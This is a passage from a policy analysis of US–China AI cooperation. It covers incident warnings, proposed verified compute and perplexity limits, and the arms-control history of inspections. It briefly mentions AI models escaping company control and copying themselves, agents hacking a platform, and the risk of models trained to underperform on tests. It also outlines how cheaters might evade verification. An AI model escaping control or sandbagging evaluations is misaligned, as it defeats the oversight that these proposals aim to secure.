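A first warning needs to include only the times, the addresses and whether the model is still running. After fixing the flaw, the company could explain how the model got out, and it might never need to disclose the model's abilities. The trade-off between transparency and security is therefore much milder than for nuclear command. But even a short warning would reveal that an American company had lost control of an unreleased model, which Beijing could use for propaganda.

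Whether China would believe an American accident report depends on how honest it expects Washington to be. Suppose Chinese defenders find an automated intrusion from American servers and think it equally likely to be an accident or a deliberate attack. They expect Washington to report 90 percent of accidents, but also to send a false accident report as cover for 30 percent of attacks. If a report arrives, the chance that the intrusion is an accident rises from 50 to 75 percent. If none arrives, it falls to 12.5 percent.

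The more reliable the channel is, the more alarming silence becomes. If an American company hesitates for a day while its lawyers discuss what to disclose, Chinese officials may conclude that they are under attack. If they instead know that companies are slow and expect to hear about only half of all accidents, silence leaves a 42 percent chance of an accident, but a warning raises the chance only to about 63 percent. The governments should not open the channel until companies have a legal duty to report quickly and have practised doing so.

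The sender could also make its warning more credible by shutting the model down, as the 1971 agreement required for a stray weapon. OpenAI says it can now halt a job's model output within 35 seconds. If the United States announces that an intrusion will stop within a minute and it does, China has much less reason to retaliate, though it still cannot be sure the intrusion was an accident. This would not work if the model had copied itself to servers outside the company's control.

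### Finance officials, chips and companies

It is unusual for a finance minister to run an early-warning system for out-of-control AI. The main reason for this choice seems to be that the Bessent–He channel already works. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the September discussion took place at the eighth round of the two countries' economic and trade consultations. Both men have direct access to their presidents, while the 2024 Geneva meeting of diplomats and security officials did not lead to a second.

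However, this arrangement makes the channel depend on trade. The current tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027, and if it collapses, one side may stop attending any of the talks that the same officials run. Bessent and He could negotiate the rules and then hand the daily work to network-defence agencies that are staffed around the clock. These agencies would be the closest equivalent to the navies in the Incidents at Sea agreement.

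Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said that controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were not part of the September talks, Stanciuc reports. China has long wanted to reopen these controls. China Daily's editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) accused Washington of contradicting its calls for cooperation on AI by restricting high-tech exports. Four days later, and three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened the restrictions again.

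Excluding chips makes sense for an incident channel, though China's complaint is understandable. Both countries benefit from knowing when an intrusion is an accident, so neither should need a concession in return for telling the other. If warnings became part of a bargain over chips, each side could threaten to withhold them, and an export dispute could lead one country to mistake an accident for a cyberattack. Chips would be harder to leave out of talks on limiting AI itself, since they determine how much AI each country can build.

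Companies have most of the information that the channel needs. Before the September talks, Nikkei reported that the American side planned to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. But their governments have given companies reasons to be careful about sharing it. On 8 September, according to Huxiu, three American agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of "distillation", which means training a model on a rival model's output. An American company that sent a Chinese company a detailed description of its own model's failures could expect difficult questions from Congress.

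Bessent thinks that responsibility lies with the developers. He blamed OpenAI's management, not "a group of agents", for an incident in which AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and said that the laboratories could slow down at any time. Holding managers responsible gives them a reason to prevent incidents, but may also give them one to keep quiet when incidents happen. Aviation regulators have dealt with this problem by protecting people who promptly report their own mistakes while still punishing those who hide them, and a similar rule would suit AI.

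### Unofficial expert talks

American and Chinese experts began discussing these questions before their governments did. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing started a dialogue on AI and security in 2019, and its participants have worked on a shared glossary. In 2023, staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met Chinese experts privately in Geneva.

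Scientists from China and the West proposed several red lines for AI at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing in March 2024. These included that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, or carry out serious cyberattacks on its own. The scientists intended the red lines as prohibitions, but governments could also use them as a list of incidents to report. Governments would find this easier to accept, since they can promise to report that a model copied itself without promising that none ever will.

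Many of the Chinese participants are close enough to their government to know what it might consider, but few would know what its intelligence agencies or military do with AI. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks official cooperation could start with small exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but he also warned that distrust could hold it back, according to EconoTimes.

The experts' most useful next step would be to test the channel in a simulation before it is set up. One team could play OpenAI and the American agencies, and another could play Chinese network defenders who see the intrusion but don't know its cause. After a few rounds, the experts would know how long a warning takes to arrive, which details the defenders use, and how often the defenders mistake an accident for an attack. The experts should then reverse the roles, so that a Chinese company loses control of its model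 and Beijing has to decide what to tell Washington.

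## Proposals for verified limits on advanced AI

An incident channel would let the United States and China warn each other about an AI system that had got out of control, but it would not limit how fast either country built new systems. The most ambitious idea for talks is an agreement that limits how powerful AI systems become, or how governments and companies may use them. Researchers and AI companies, rather than governments, have made the most detailed proposals.

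One of the most far-reaching proposals is *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project, a group of American forecasters, published in July 2026. In its scenario, called Plan A, humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Cotra (2026) explains in *Total research transparency would be nice* that Plan A is basically an arms control deal in which the United States and China regulate frontier AI together, so that neither has to worry about the other cutting corners. Everyone could see almost anything that an AI researcher could see, such as training code or the design of a model. Governments would discuss whatever alarmed them and perhaps ban it.

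New START's inspectors saw warheads only under covers, because neither side would show the other its designs. Plan A would make the AI equivalent of those designs public. Most other proposals try to check compliance with a rule while keeping the models secret.

### What an agreement could limit

The simplest limit is on training compute, for example a ban on training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. A capability limit would ban models that score above a set level on a dangerous skill, such as helping to make biological weapons. A deployment limit would let developers build a model but not release it widely until tests showed the risks were manageable.

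According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues at RAND and elsewhere, inspectors would face much the same task in all three cases. They would have to establish which model, data and code the other side had really used, and could then run whatever test the agreement required.

Of compute, capability and deployment, compute is the easiest to count because it requires physical chips, but it is only a rough guide to danger. A capability limit is closer to what governments care about. But Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that the science of testing models is at an early stage, and a developer that expected a test could train its model to do badly on it. A deployment limit may be the easiest to accept, since research could continue, but a rule about wide release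 would not cover a powerful model that a military kept to itself.

### Why advocates want something like a nuclear treaty

Advocates of verified limits worry that advanced AI could make weapons of mass destruction easier to build, or escape human control. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (2026), by the forum writer josefely, explains that if one country slowed down on its own, its rival might take the lead and run the same risks. Both countries might prefer a joint pause to a race and still end up racing, because neither could tell whether the other had paused.

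Even imperfect verification can change this calculation. Suppose a country gains *G* if it cheats undetected. If its rival catches it, both return to an open race and the cheating country loses *L*. With a chance *q* of detection, cheating is worthwhile only if (1 − *q*)*G* is greater than *qL*, so the agreement deters cheating when *q* is above *G*/(*G* + *L*). If *L* is 10, the chance of detection must be above about 33 percent when *G* is 5, and above about 91 percent when *G* is 100.

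Many advocates of verified limits expect the first country with superintelligence to gain an enormous advantage, but the larger that advantage, the better the verification has to be.

### How many chips a forbidden run would need

If an agreement banned training runs above 10²⁶ operations, a modern AI chip delivering 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would take about 2.9 million days to reach the limit. A cheat would therefore need about 29,000 chips to reach it in 100 days. If each chip and its share of the cooling drew 1.4 kilowatts, the site would use about 40 megawatts, as much as 30,000 American homes. Analysts could probably spot a building like that in satellite images, but they couldn't tell from the images whether it was training a forbidden model or running a permitted one.

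A cheat could complete a large training run with 2,900 chips in 1,000 days, though the result might be out of date by then. A cheat could also spread the work over many smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could together carry out a large run, so inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data centres. They think tracking chips from the factory would be more reliable than searching for secret buildings, since the supply chain for advanced chips is narrow.

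The low-tech way to verify limits on advanced AI is to send inspectors to count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to make sure none are removed. Governments could start immediately if they were willing to let the inspectors in.

A less intrusive method would have the chips report their own locations. A trusted server sends a message to a chip and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. A cheat could delay the reply, which would make the chip look further away than it is, but could not speed it up. The weak point is that anyone who extracted the secret key the chip uses to prove its identity could have a different machine answer from the approved location.

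Small gaps in the records would matter. If factories had made five million of these chips and inspectors could account for 99 percent of them, the missing 50,000 could complete a forbidden run in 58 days. But chips also break and records get lost, so the gap alone would not prove cheating.

### Six layers of evidence

Inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing. Baker and colleagues divide this into checking that declared work is what the operator says it is and that nobody is doing large amounts of undeclared work in known or hidden data centres. They propose six largely independent layers of verification, and the table describes how ready each was in 2025.

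| Layer | What it observes | What it could detect | How a cheat might escape | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip's own record of its work | Programs that differ from the declared ones | A hidden flaw in the chip, or older chips without the features | Basic versions common; versions secure against a state still needed work |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Traffic that does not fit the declared work | Disguised traffic or a compromised tap | Needed development; strongest versions needed new hardware |
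| Physical sensors | Power use and similar measurements | More computing than the operator declared | Fake jobs that pass a partial check | Unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblowers | What staff know | False declarations and hidden sites | A small, loyal team | Could start with little preparation |
| Interviews | Staff accounts | Contradictions between accounts | Well-prepared liars | Could start with little preparation |
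| National intelligence | Intercepts, agents and hacked systems | Any kind of violation | Good secrecy | Already in use |

Chips already have some useful security features because companies want them for ordinary cybersecurity. Secure boot lets a machine start only with approved software, and Confidential Computing protects data while a chip is processing it. Versions of these features built for a treaty could record enough about a chip's work for inspectors to check it without seeing the model. But China would have to trust records from chips that American companies designed, and the United States would have to trust that the Chinese owners had not altered them. Baker and colleagues therefore want open designs and ways to scan finished chips for hidden changes.

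Network taps rely on the fact that chips training a large model must constantly exchange results. Both sides would have to examine the taps, since the operator would fear leaks of the model and the inspectors would fear false readings.

Scher and Thiergart describe a related device called FlexHEG ("flexible hardware-enabled guarantee"), a secure processor that sits next to an AI chip. It can save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips the chip communicates with. Its case can destroy the chip if it detects tampering. In November 2024, they estimated that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

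Sensors make possible what researchers call compute accounting. Suppose power readings suggest that a data centre's 50,000 chips worked for 100 days, or 5 million chip-days in total. The operator lists what the chips were doing, and inspectors repeat randomly chosen parts of that work on a separate computer cluster. A run of 10²⁶ operations needs 2.9 million chip-days, so once inspectors have confirmed about 42 percent of the total, the unconfirmed remainder is too small to hide such a run at that site. If the limit were 10²⁵ operations, they would have to confirm about 94 percent.

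Inspectors have to repeat the work on machines that both governments trust not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". A cheat might write fake jobs that look right when inspectors repeat only part of them. Honest operators could fail the check because the same AI calculation can give slightly different results on different machines.

Limiting the connections between groups of chips might avoid much of this. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips with fast links inside the group and very slow links outside it. For example, a model with 100 billion parameters might produce 200 gigabytes of updates at each training step. Sending them over a link that carries one megabyte a second would take more than two days, and training takes many thousands of steps. The same link could still carry text answers to thousands of users. Inspectors would need to see the cables,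 but they wouldn't need access to the code. If a cheat learned to compress the updates a hundredfold, sending them would take only about half an hour per step, so the limit would have to tighten as training methods improved.

Whistleblowing needs no new technology, but its value depends on how many people know the secret. If 500 people work on a hidden project and each has a 0.5 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one reports it that year is about 92 percent. With 50 people, it is about 22 percent. As AI takes over more research work, a secret project may need fewer people, which would make whistleblowing less reliable just as the models become more dangerous.

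Checking a capability limit also requires confirming that the model being tested is the one the developer has deployed. A secure part of a chip could do this while running only code that both sides had approved. Neither side would see the other's secrets, though Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could resist a determined government.

A small, loyal team at a hidden site could defeat several of the six layers at once. If each layer had an even chance of missing a violation, all six would therefore miss it more often than the 1.6 percent expected if their failures were independent. Taps and sensors work only where someone has installed them. Most of the technical methods still need years of development, according to Scher and Thiergart, but physical access can often substitute for them. Governments that allow inspectors less access will therefore have to wait longer for an agreement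 they can verify.

### The trouble with 10²⁶

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first, and calls it "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. An agreement with a limit of 10²⁶ operations would have allowed most of the year's Claude models.

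Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that a rule based only on this threshold had failed to cover the Hugging Face hacking incident. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Under the earlier assumptions, 10²⁵ operations would take 2,900 chips 100 days. Baker and colleagues designed their six layers for activities that use thousands of chips for several months, so a computation of this size is near the bottom of their range.

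The lower threshold would not be enough for long either. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that better software cuts the compute needed to reach a given capability around sixfold each year. If that trend continued, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would soon need very few chips.

| Years from now | Operations needed | Chips needed for 100 days |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 |
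| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4,800 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 800 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 130 |

In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's statement covers only most of its models and that the strongest ones may have used more compute. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that newer methods could reproduce it with 10²⁶. If so, a limit of 10²⁶ might still restrict the most capable models for a while. These are one commenter's guesses, but the general point is sound, because the effectiveness of a limit depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities require.

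Another commenter concludes that covert projects would be easier than Plan A assumed and that the plan's pause could not last as long. Plan A also makes this problem worse, because publishing all AI research would give a secret project the most efficient training methods. A compute limit could still gain a few years, but governments would have to lower it regularly and inspect more ordinary data centres each time.

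### Limiting perplexity instead

OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want to limit capability more directly. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November 2026, they argue for both building smarter AI and limiting how capable it becomes relative to people. The limits would evolve, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Downes (2026), in a short commentary on the essay, also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses this as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. The criticism is partly fair because the principles contain no numbers, but a limit that rises only when safeguards improve would still constrain developers if someone enforced it.

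The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. If the model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the *i*th word that actually appears, its average loss over *N* words is

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ

and its perplexity is *e* to the power *L*. (Real models use pieces of words.) For example, if a model gives the correct next word probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing each time between four equally likely words. Lower is better, so a capability limit would be a floor that perplexity must not fall below.

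Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published the company's own figures a few days earlier. He proposed that developers agree not to cross common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

A perplexity limit has a clear advantage over a compute limit because it still applies when better software lets a developer reach the same perplexity with, for example, a sixth of the compute. A compute limit would become much weaker.

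Kaplan, a scientist at Anthropic, welcomes the data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and publishes Anthropic's equivalent, but objects to using perplexity as the main limit. Perplexity measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and not reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for doing tasks well. Lorica reports two further objections from Anthropic in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). A limit on pretraining would give laboratories a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and they could use the time to find better ways of training models.

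OpenAI's history supports the objection about reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to Lorica. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also had similar perplexity, though they came out almost three years apart. A limit at GPT-4's level would therefore have done little to slow OpenAI in that period. Pretraining has improved sharply since then, so a limit would restrict developers more today.

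In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much a perplexity limit might slow AI progress. Among downloadable reasoning models, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about 52 percent as fast as capability at the frontier of such models, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. If this also held for the leading companies, a perplexity limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially if the limit made developers put all their effort into the later stages of training.

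A developer could also game the measure by making a model look worse than it is. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that a model that never used the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that, but a subtler version might give a probability of one in a billion to one word in every hundred, which would add about 0.2 to the loss and raise a perplexity of 4 to about 4.9. To catch this, auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out hidden abilities.

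Larsen and colleagues share Anthropic's worry that laboratories would keep discovering better training methods that the limit kept them from using. Progress could then jump if the limit ended or somebody broke it, and anyone who stole the methods could use them at once. They still support the proposal because it would gain some time and developers could improve the standard later, provided that a reasonable third party judged compliance. That seems right for an agreement between companies. In an agreement between governments, perplexity tests could only supplement chip monitoring, since a state could submit one model for testing and secretly train a better one.

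### Company auditors as witnesses

Governments may soon have outside auditors in some of the laboratories that an agreement would cover. Mowshowitz reports that Altman has linked perplexity to the White House accord of September 2026, in which American AI companies agreed to develop safety standards. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies had agreed under the accord to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several organisations the same kind of access as its internal risk assessors, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The evaluators would verify figures on how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its compute.

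Figures on compute would be the most useful for an agreement between states. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that companies regularly report how much compute they use for developing AI, for safety research and for serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. Lifland argues that nearly all limits on AI research depend on such audited reports, because a company could otherwise do forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

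A limit on capabilities research would give companies a reason to relabel their work, for example by calling an experiment that makes a model more capable "safety research". In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than let real capabilities research escape the limit. This is a sensible rule for auditors, though companies might do less safety research if too much of it counted as capabilities research.

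A 2026 audit shows how hard it would be to turn this access into evidence for another country. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR could publish its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers. METR could at least disclose that evidence had been removed and which conclusions depended on it.

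An American reader who trusts METR can still learn a lot from such a report, but a Chinese official would have to trust an American organisation's summary of secret evidence from an American company. New START required less trust because each side sent its own inspectors to count the other's warheads. The accord's auditors would also probably not see any secret government project, where a state determined to cheat might train its model.

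A joint team of national auditors and inspectors from the other country could make company audits more persuasive abroad. The auditors could check all of a company's records. The inspectors could then pick a few entries at random and watch the auditors repeat the work on a secure cluster, learning only whether each entry was correct. Both countries would have to accept the same procedure, and Chinese companies are not part of the White House accord. Still, auditors who have practised on American companies would give negotiators a tested method to offer.

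### Secret projects, lost leads and concentrated power

Critics say that the most honest country would lose, because it would stop while its rival trained a model at a secret site and gained a decisive advantage. Supporters reply that a secret project would need chips, electricity and skilled people, and that each of the six verification layers offers another chance to detect it. Baker and colleagues add that inspectors could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. The supporters' case is fairly convincing for a training run that needs 29,000 chips, but not for one that needs 800.

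A country that is ahead may also see no reason to stop. Scher and Thiergart accept that an agreement might be unnecessary if the United States kept its lead through export controls on chips and very strong protection against the theft of its models, because it could then regulate frontier AI alone, at least in the short term. But every future administration would have to use the lead to proceed cautiously rather than to move faster, and a lead over China would not prevent the United States from losing control of its own models.

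The form of the limit would also determine which country it disadvantages. If every country had to stop at its current level, China would remain behind, as it would under a freeze on warheads. An equal ceiling at the current American level would let China catch up. Plan A proposes something closer to an equal ceiling, which should appeal more to Beijing and less to Washington.

A verification system could also give someone too much power. Features that let inspectors monitor AI chips might let a government spy on the chips' owners or switch the chips off. Better lie detectors for interviewing staff would also be useful to police states. Baker and colleagues propose limiting monitoring to very large users of compute, protecting the data that inspectors collect, and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

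These safeguards would help, but some would weaken as dangerous models came to need less compute. If such models needed only 800 chips, inspectors would have to monitor many universities and ordinary businesses. Requiring both Washington and Beijing to approve a shutdown would protect them from each other, but third countries would also need a say in case both powers wanted to hold them back.

Finally, an agreement needs some response to cheating. Plan A is meant to create "mutually assured compute destruction", and Fujimoto and Benz describe a similar idea, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states sabotage any rival that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance. This kind of deterrence works only if data centres stay vulnerable, whereas in nuclear deterrence both sides are safer when their weapons can survive an attack. A government that feared sabotage would have good reason to hide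 its chips or move them underground, which would make them harder for inspectors to count. A mistaken report of a secret training run could also lead to an attack on a country that had complied with the agreement. To reduce both risks, the parties could promise never to attack a declared data centre while its owner allowed inspections, which would make declaring a data centre safer than hiding it.

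## How much the parties can reveal safely

A list of data centres that helps inspectors can also help saboteurs, so a government may refuse to share one even if it has nothing to hide. All six cases involve this problem to some degree. The table compares what each arrangement reveals, or would reveal if governments adopted it.

| Case | What it reveals | To whom | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
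| New START | Where each missile and bomber is, and how many warheads each missile carries | The other party, with some totals made public | The other party's inspectors and satellites |
| Strategic Stability Dialogue | Each side's worries and negotiating positions | The other delegation, with briefings for allies | Nobody |
| Shenzhen declaration | Shared principles | Everyone | Nobody |
| Human-control pledges | A policy | Everyone | Nobody |
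| US–China AI channel | Warnings of incidents, with contents still to be agreed | The other government | The receiver, partly, from its own network records |
| Verified limits on AI | Numbers of chips and what they are computing; under Plan A, nearly all AI research | Inspectors; under Plan A, everyone | Inspectors, sensors and intelligence agencies |

Of these arrangements, only New START required two rivals to exchange detailed military information and check it in person. The dialogue, the declaration and the pledges required little disclosure, so governments could accept them easily, but rivals learned little from them.

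"Unprecedented transparency" about nuclear weapons would mean counting every warhead. New START did not count tactical weapons or warheads in storage. According to *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026), the treaty's last data exchanges showed 2,893 deployed warheads for the United States and Russia combined, just over a third of the roughly 8,100 in their military stockpiles. To count the rest, inspectors would have to enter storage sites and confirm that the objects in containers were real warheads.

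For AI, Plan A would go further by revealing knowledge that a rival can use. A country can use its rival's training code the same day it reads it, whereas learning that the rival has 30 missiles at a base does not help it build a missile. New START's warhead covers kept inspectors from gaining such usable knowledge, so publishing AI research would reverse past practice.

### Why more openness can prevent a deal

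Coe and Vaynman (2019) note in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, or 2.2 percent of its output. Two rivals could often negotiate the same balance of power without the expense of an arms race. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman think this explanation is incomplete, because a country can remove the fear by letting in enough inspectors. In their model, if inspections had no other effect, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

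But inspectors also see things that have nothing to do with the agreement. Coe and Vaynman therefore argue that inspections must be likely enough to expose cheating to deter it, but must not reveal so much that the inspecting country would do better by attacking, or by building weapons to exploit what it has learned, than by keeping the deal. If deterring cheating takes more openness than is safe, no deal is possible, even if both countries want one.

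How much the requirements conflict depends on what an agreement limits. To check a ban on producing material for nuclear weapons, inspectors would visit a few large plants that work slowly. A small team could turn that material into bombs quickly and pass the work off as conventional explosives testing, so inspectors checking a ban on this step would need access to many military bases. That access would expose far more unrelated secrets.

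### The historical evidence

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. They calculate that the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries.

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing UN inspectors. The inspectors needed to see Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide a weapons programme, but he also lived in them. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American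 officials took Iraq's refusals as evidence that it was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

Coe and Vaynman argue that without this danger Iraq would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive inspections, and there would have been no war. This claim is too strong because, as they mention, Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, which gave it another reason to dislike permanent inspections.

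Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. Shipyards took years to build a battleship, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep count. Aircraft were harder to track because a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers, and only inspectors could tell what it was doing. Britain opposed inspections because they would reveal that its stocks of war material were dangerously low, a shortage the minister in charge of the navy called the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain feared that if France found out, France would stop relying on Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

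The INF Treaty negotiations are the most instructive case because the same two governments first failed and then succeeded in limiting the same missiles. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised they could not accept their own proposal either, since it would let Soviet inspectors into sensitive American factories. In the second round, the United States asked for access to only one Soviet production plant. A sensor at the exit would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing technical details of permitted missiles.

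Soviet leaders also changed their minds. They concluded that their military opposed inspections mainly to hide its waste and incompetence, and that inspections would have little effect on the balance of power. This supports Coe and Vaynman's theory, but the new inspection plan was not the only change between the two rounds. Mikhail Gorbachev had also come to power, and he wanted better relations with the West.

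The theory is better at explaining why governments fail to reach agreements than why agreements end. The United States and Russia accepted the risks of New START's inspections for nine years, and the treaty broke down over Ukraine. But war can also make inspections riskier. When Vladimir Putin suspended New START, he complained that the West wanted to inspect Russian bases while helping Ukraine attack them.

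### Why AI is a hard case

How much the parties can reveal safely also depends on the kind of technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) examines how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses of 24 technologies that states have used as weapons, and how widely the armed forces and the economy use each one. Some of the technologies changed over time, so the study covers 29 episodes. When military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors have to look more closely, and the more widely the technology is used, the more a close inspection reveals about other things.

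| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | 2 episodes, including long-range missiles since 1970 | 16 episodes, including warships and artillery |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | 6 episodes, including nuclear technology | 5 episodes, including drones and cyber weapons |

The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so inspectors have to go inside to tell which. These visits reveal little about the country's tanks or aircraft, which is why many governments have allowed them.

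Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand corner the "dead zone", where inspectors need to see a lot and what they see is very sensitive. The only arms control agreement they found there was the Biological Weapons Convention, which had major verification problems. Space technology moved into the dead zone in the 1970s, because a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to put the American Space Shuttle on a list of banned anti-satellite weapons. The Americans insisted that it was not a weapon but struggled to prove it, and three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed.

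Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone too and expect attempts to control military AI to fail. They suggest rules about behaviour instead, because other countries can see the effects of an action without inspecting the software behind it. But a victim can respond only after the damage is done, which might be acceptable for a rule against interfering with satellites but not for one against disabling a country's nuclear command system.

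The study's forecast for AI is plausible, but it does not come directly from the data. AI is not one of the 24 technologies, because the study left out those that only support or improve other weapons. The forecast also assumes that governments would try to limit military AI while leaving civilian AI alone. A limit on all very large training runs would not require inspectors to tell the two apart.

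Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from the interwar years, when the great powers could have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles, civilian and military. The ban would have been easy to check but would have badly hurt their economies. A limit on AI training could do similar economic harm if it blocked many useful civilian models, but would do much less if it affected only a handful of the largest runs.

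Secrecy can also delay talks until limits are harder to agree on. In *Controlling Tomorrow*, Canfil (2019) uses secrecy to explain why states mostly limit weapons that already exist rather than those that might soon be built. States hide new technology so that rivals cannot copy it, but this also makes it hard for them to judge who is ahead and by how much. By the time the leading state discovers that others are catching up, the technology is usually emerging or already in use. Early limits therefore appeal only to an unusually far-sighted leading state that expects to lose its advantage soon. Canfil supports this argument with the cases of weather weapons and deep-sea launch systems, and with data on early agreements since 1850.

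A related obstacle is that states want to keep their options open while they are starting to adopt a technology, according to Perry World House, which cites Canfil's later article, *The Opacity Trap* (2026). This is a reason to exchange some information about AI progress before there is any limit to verify. Audited figures on computing power, for example, could show Washington that its lead over China was shrinking, but they could also show that the lead was large and make Washington less interested in a deal.

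### A worked example

Suppose a country gains 3 if it cheats undetected and loses 6 if its rival catches it. By the formula used earlier for limits on AI, inspections must catch at least 3/(3 + 6), or one third, of violations to deter cheating.

Suppose also that the disclosure needed to reach a detection rate of *q* does the country 20*q*² of harm. The harm rises faster than the detection rate because inspectors can start with fairly innocuous facts, such as totals, but need more sensitive ones to catch the remaining cheats. At a detection rate of one in three, the harm is about 2.2, so the country should sign if the agreement is worth 5 to it. It could accept a detection rate of up to 50 percent before the harm exceeded the agreement's value.

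Now suppose AI lets the rival learn three times as much from the same data. It might, for instance, combine years of notifications with satellite images to predict where mobile launchers will hide. The loss from disclosure at a detection rate of one in three is now about 6.7, which is more than the country can accept. The highest detection rate it can accept is about 29 percent, which is too low to deter cheating, so the deal fails even though neither country's intentions have changed.

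Chinese leaders already worry that openness about their nuclear forces would help the United States target those forces. Perkovich writes in *No Losers*, an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, that they regard this as common sense.

AI could also save the agreement. Suppose that better analysis of satellite images lets the rival catch one violation in five on its own. Inspections then need to catch only one in six of the rest. The country's loss from inspections is then about 1.7, even though each piece of data is worth three times as much as before, so the agreement holds again. But the same satellites might find the country's mobile launchers, which would give the country a new reason to build more.

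### Checking a warhead without seeing its design

Better inspection methods can also make disclosure less risky. They would be especially useful for a treaty that required countries to dismantle warheads, because a country could cheat by handing over fakes and keeping the real ones. A detailed radiation measurement would expose a fake but would also reveal the design of a real warhead.

Researchers have therefore looked for ways to compare an object with a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. Inspectors could take this reference warhead from a randomly chosen missile in service, since a country is unlikely to put fakes on its working missiles. If the object matches the reference warhead, it is genuine too, and the inspectors need not learn what either looks like inside.

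One approach is an information barrier, a device that measures the object in detail but shows only a simple result. Both sides have to trust it, but the inspectors may fear a hidden switch that makes fakes pass, and the owner may fear a hidden memory that records the design. Checking for either is very hard with modern electronics, because a single chip can contain millions of parts too small for X-rays to show.

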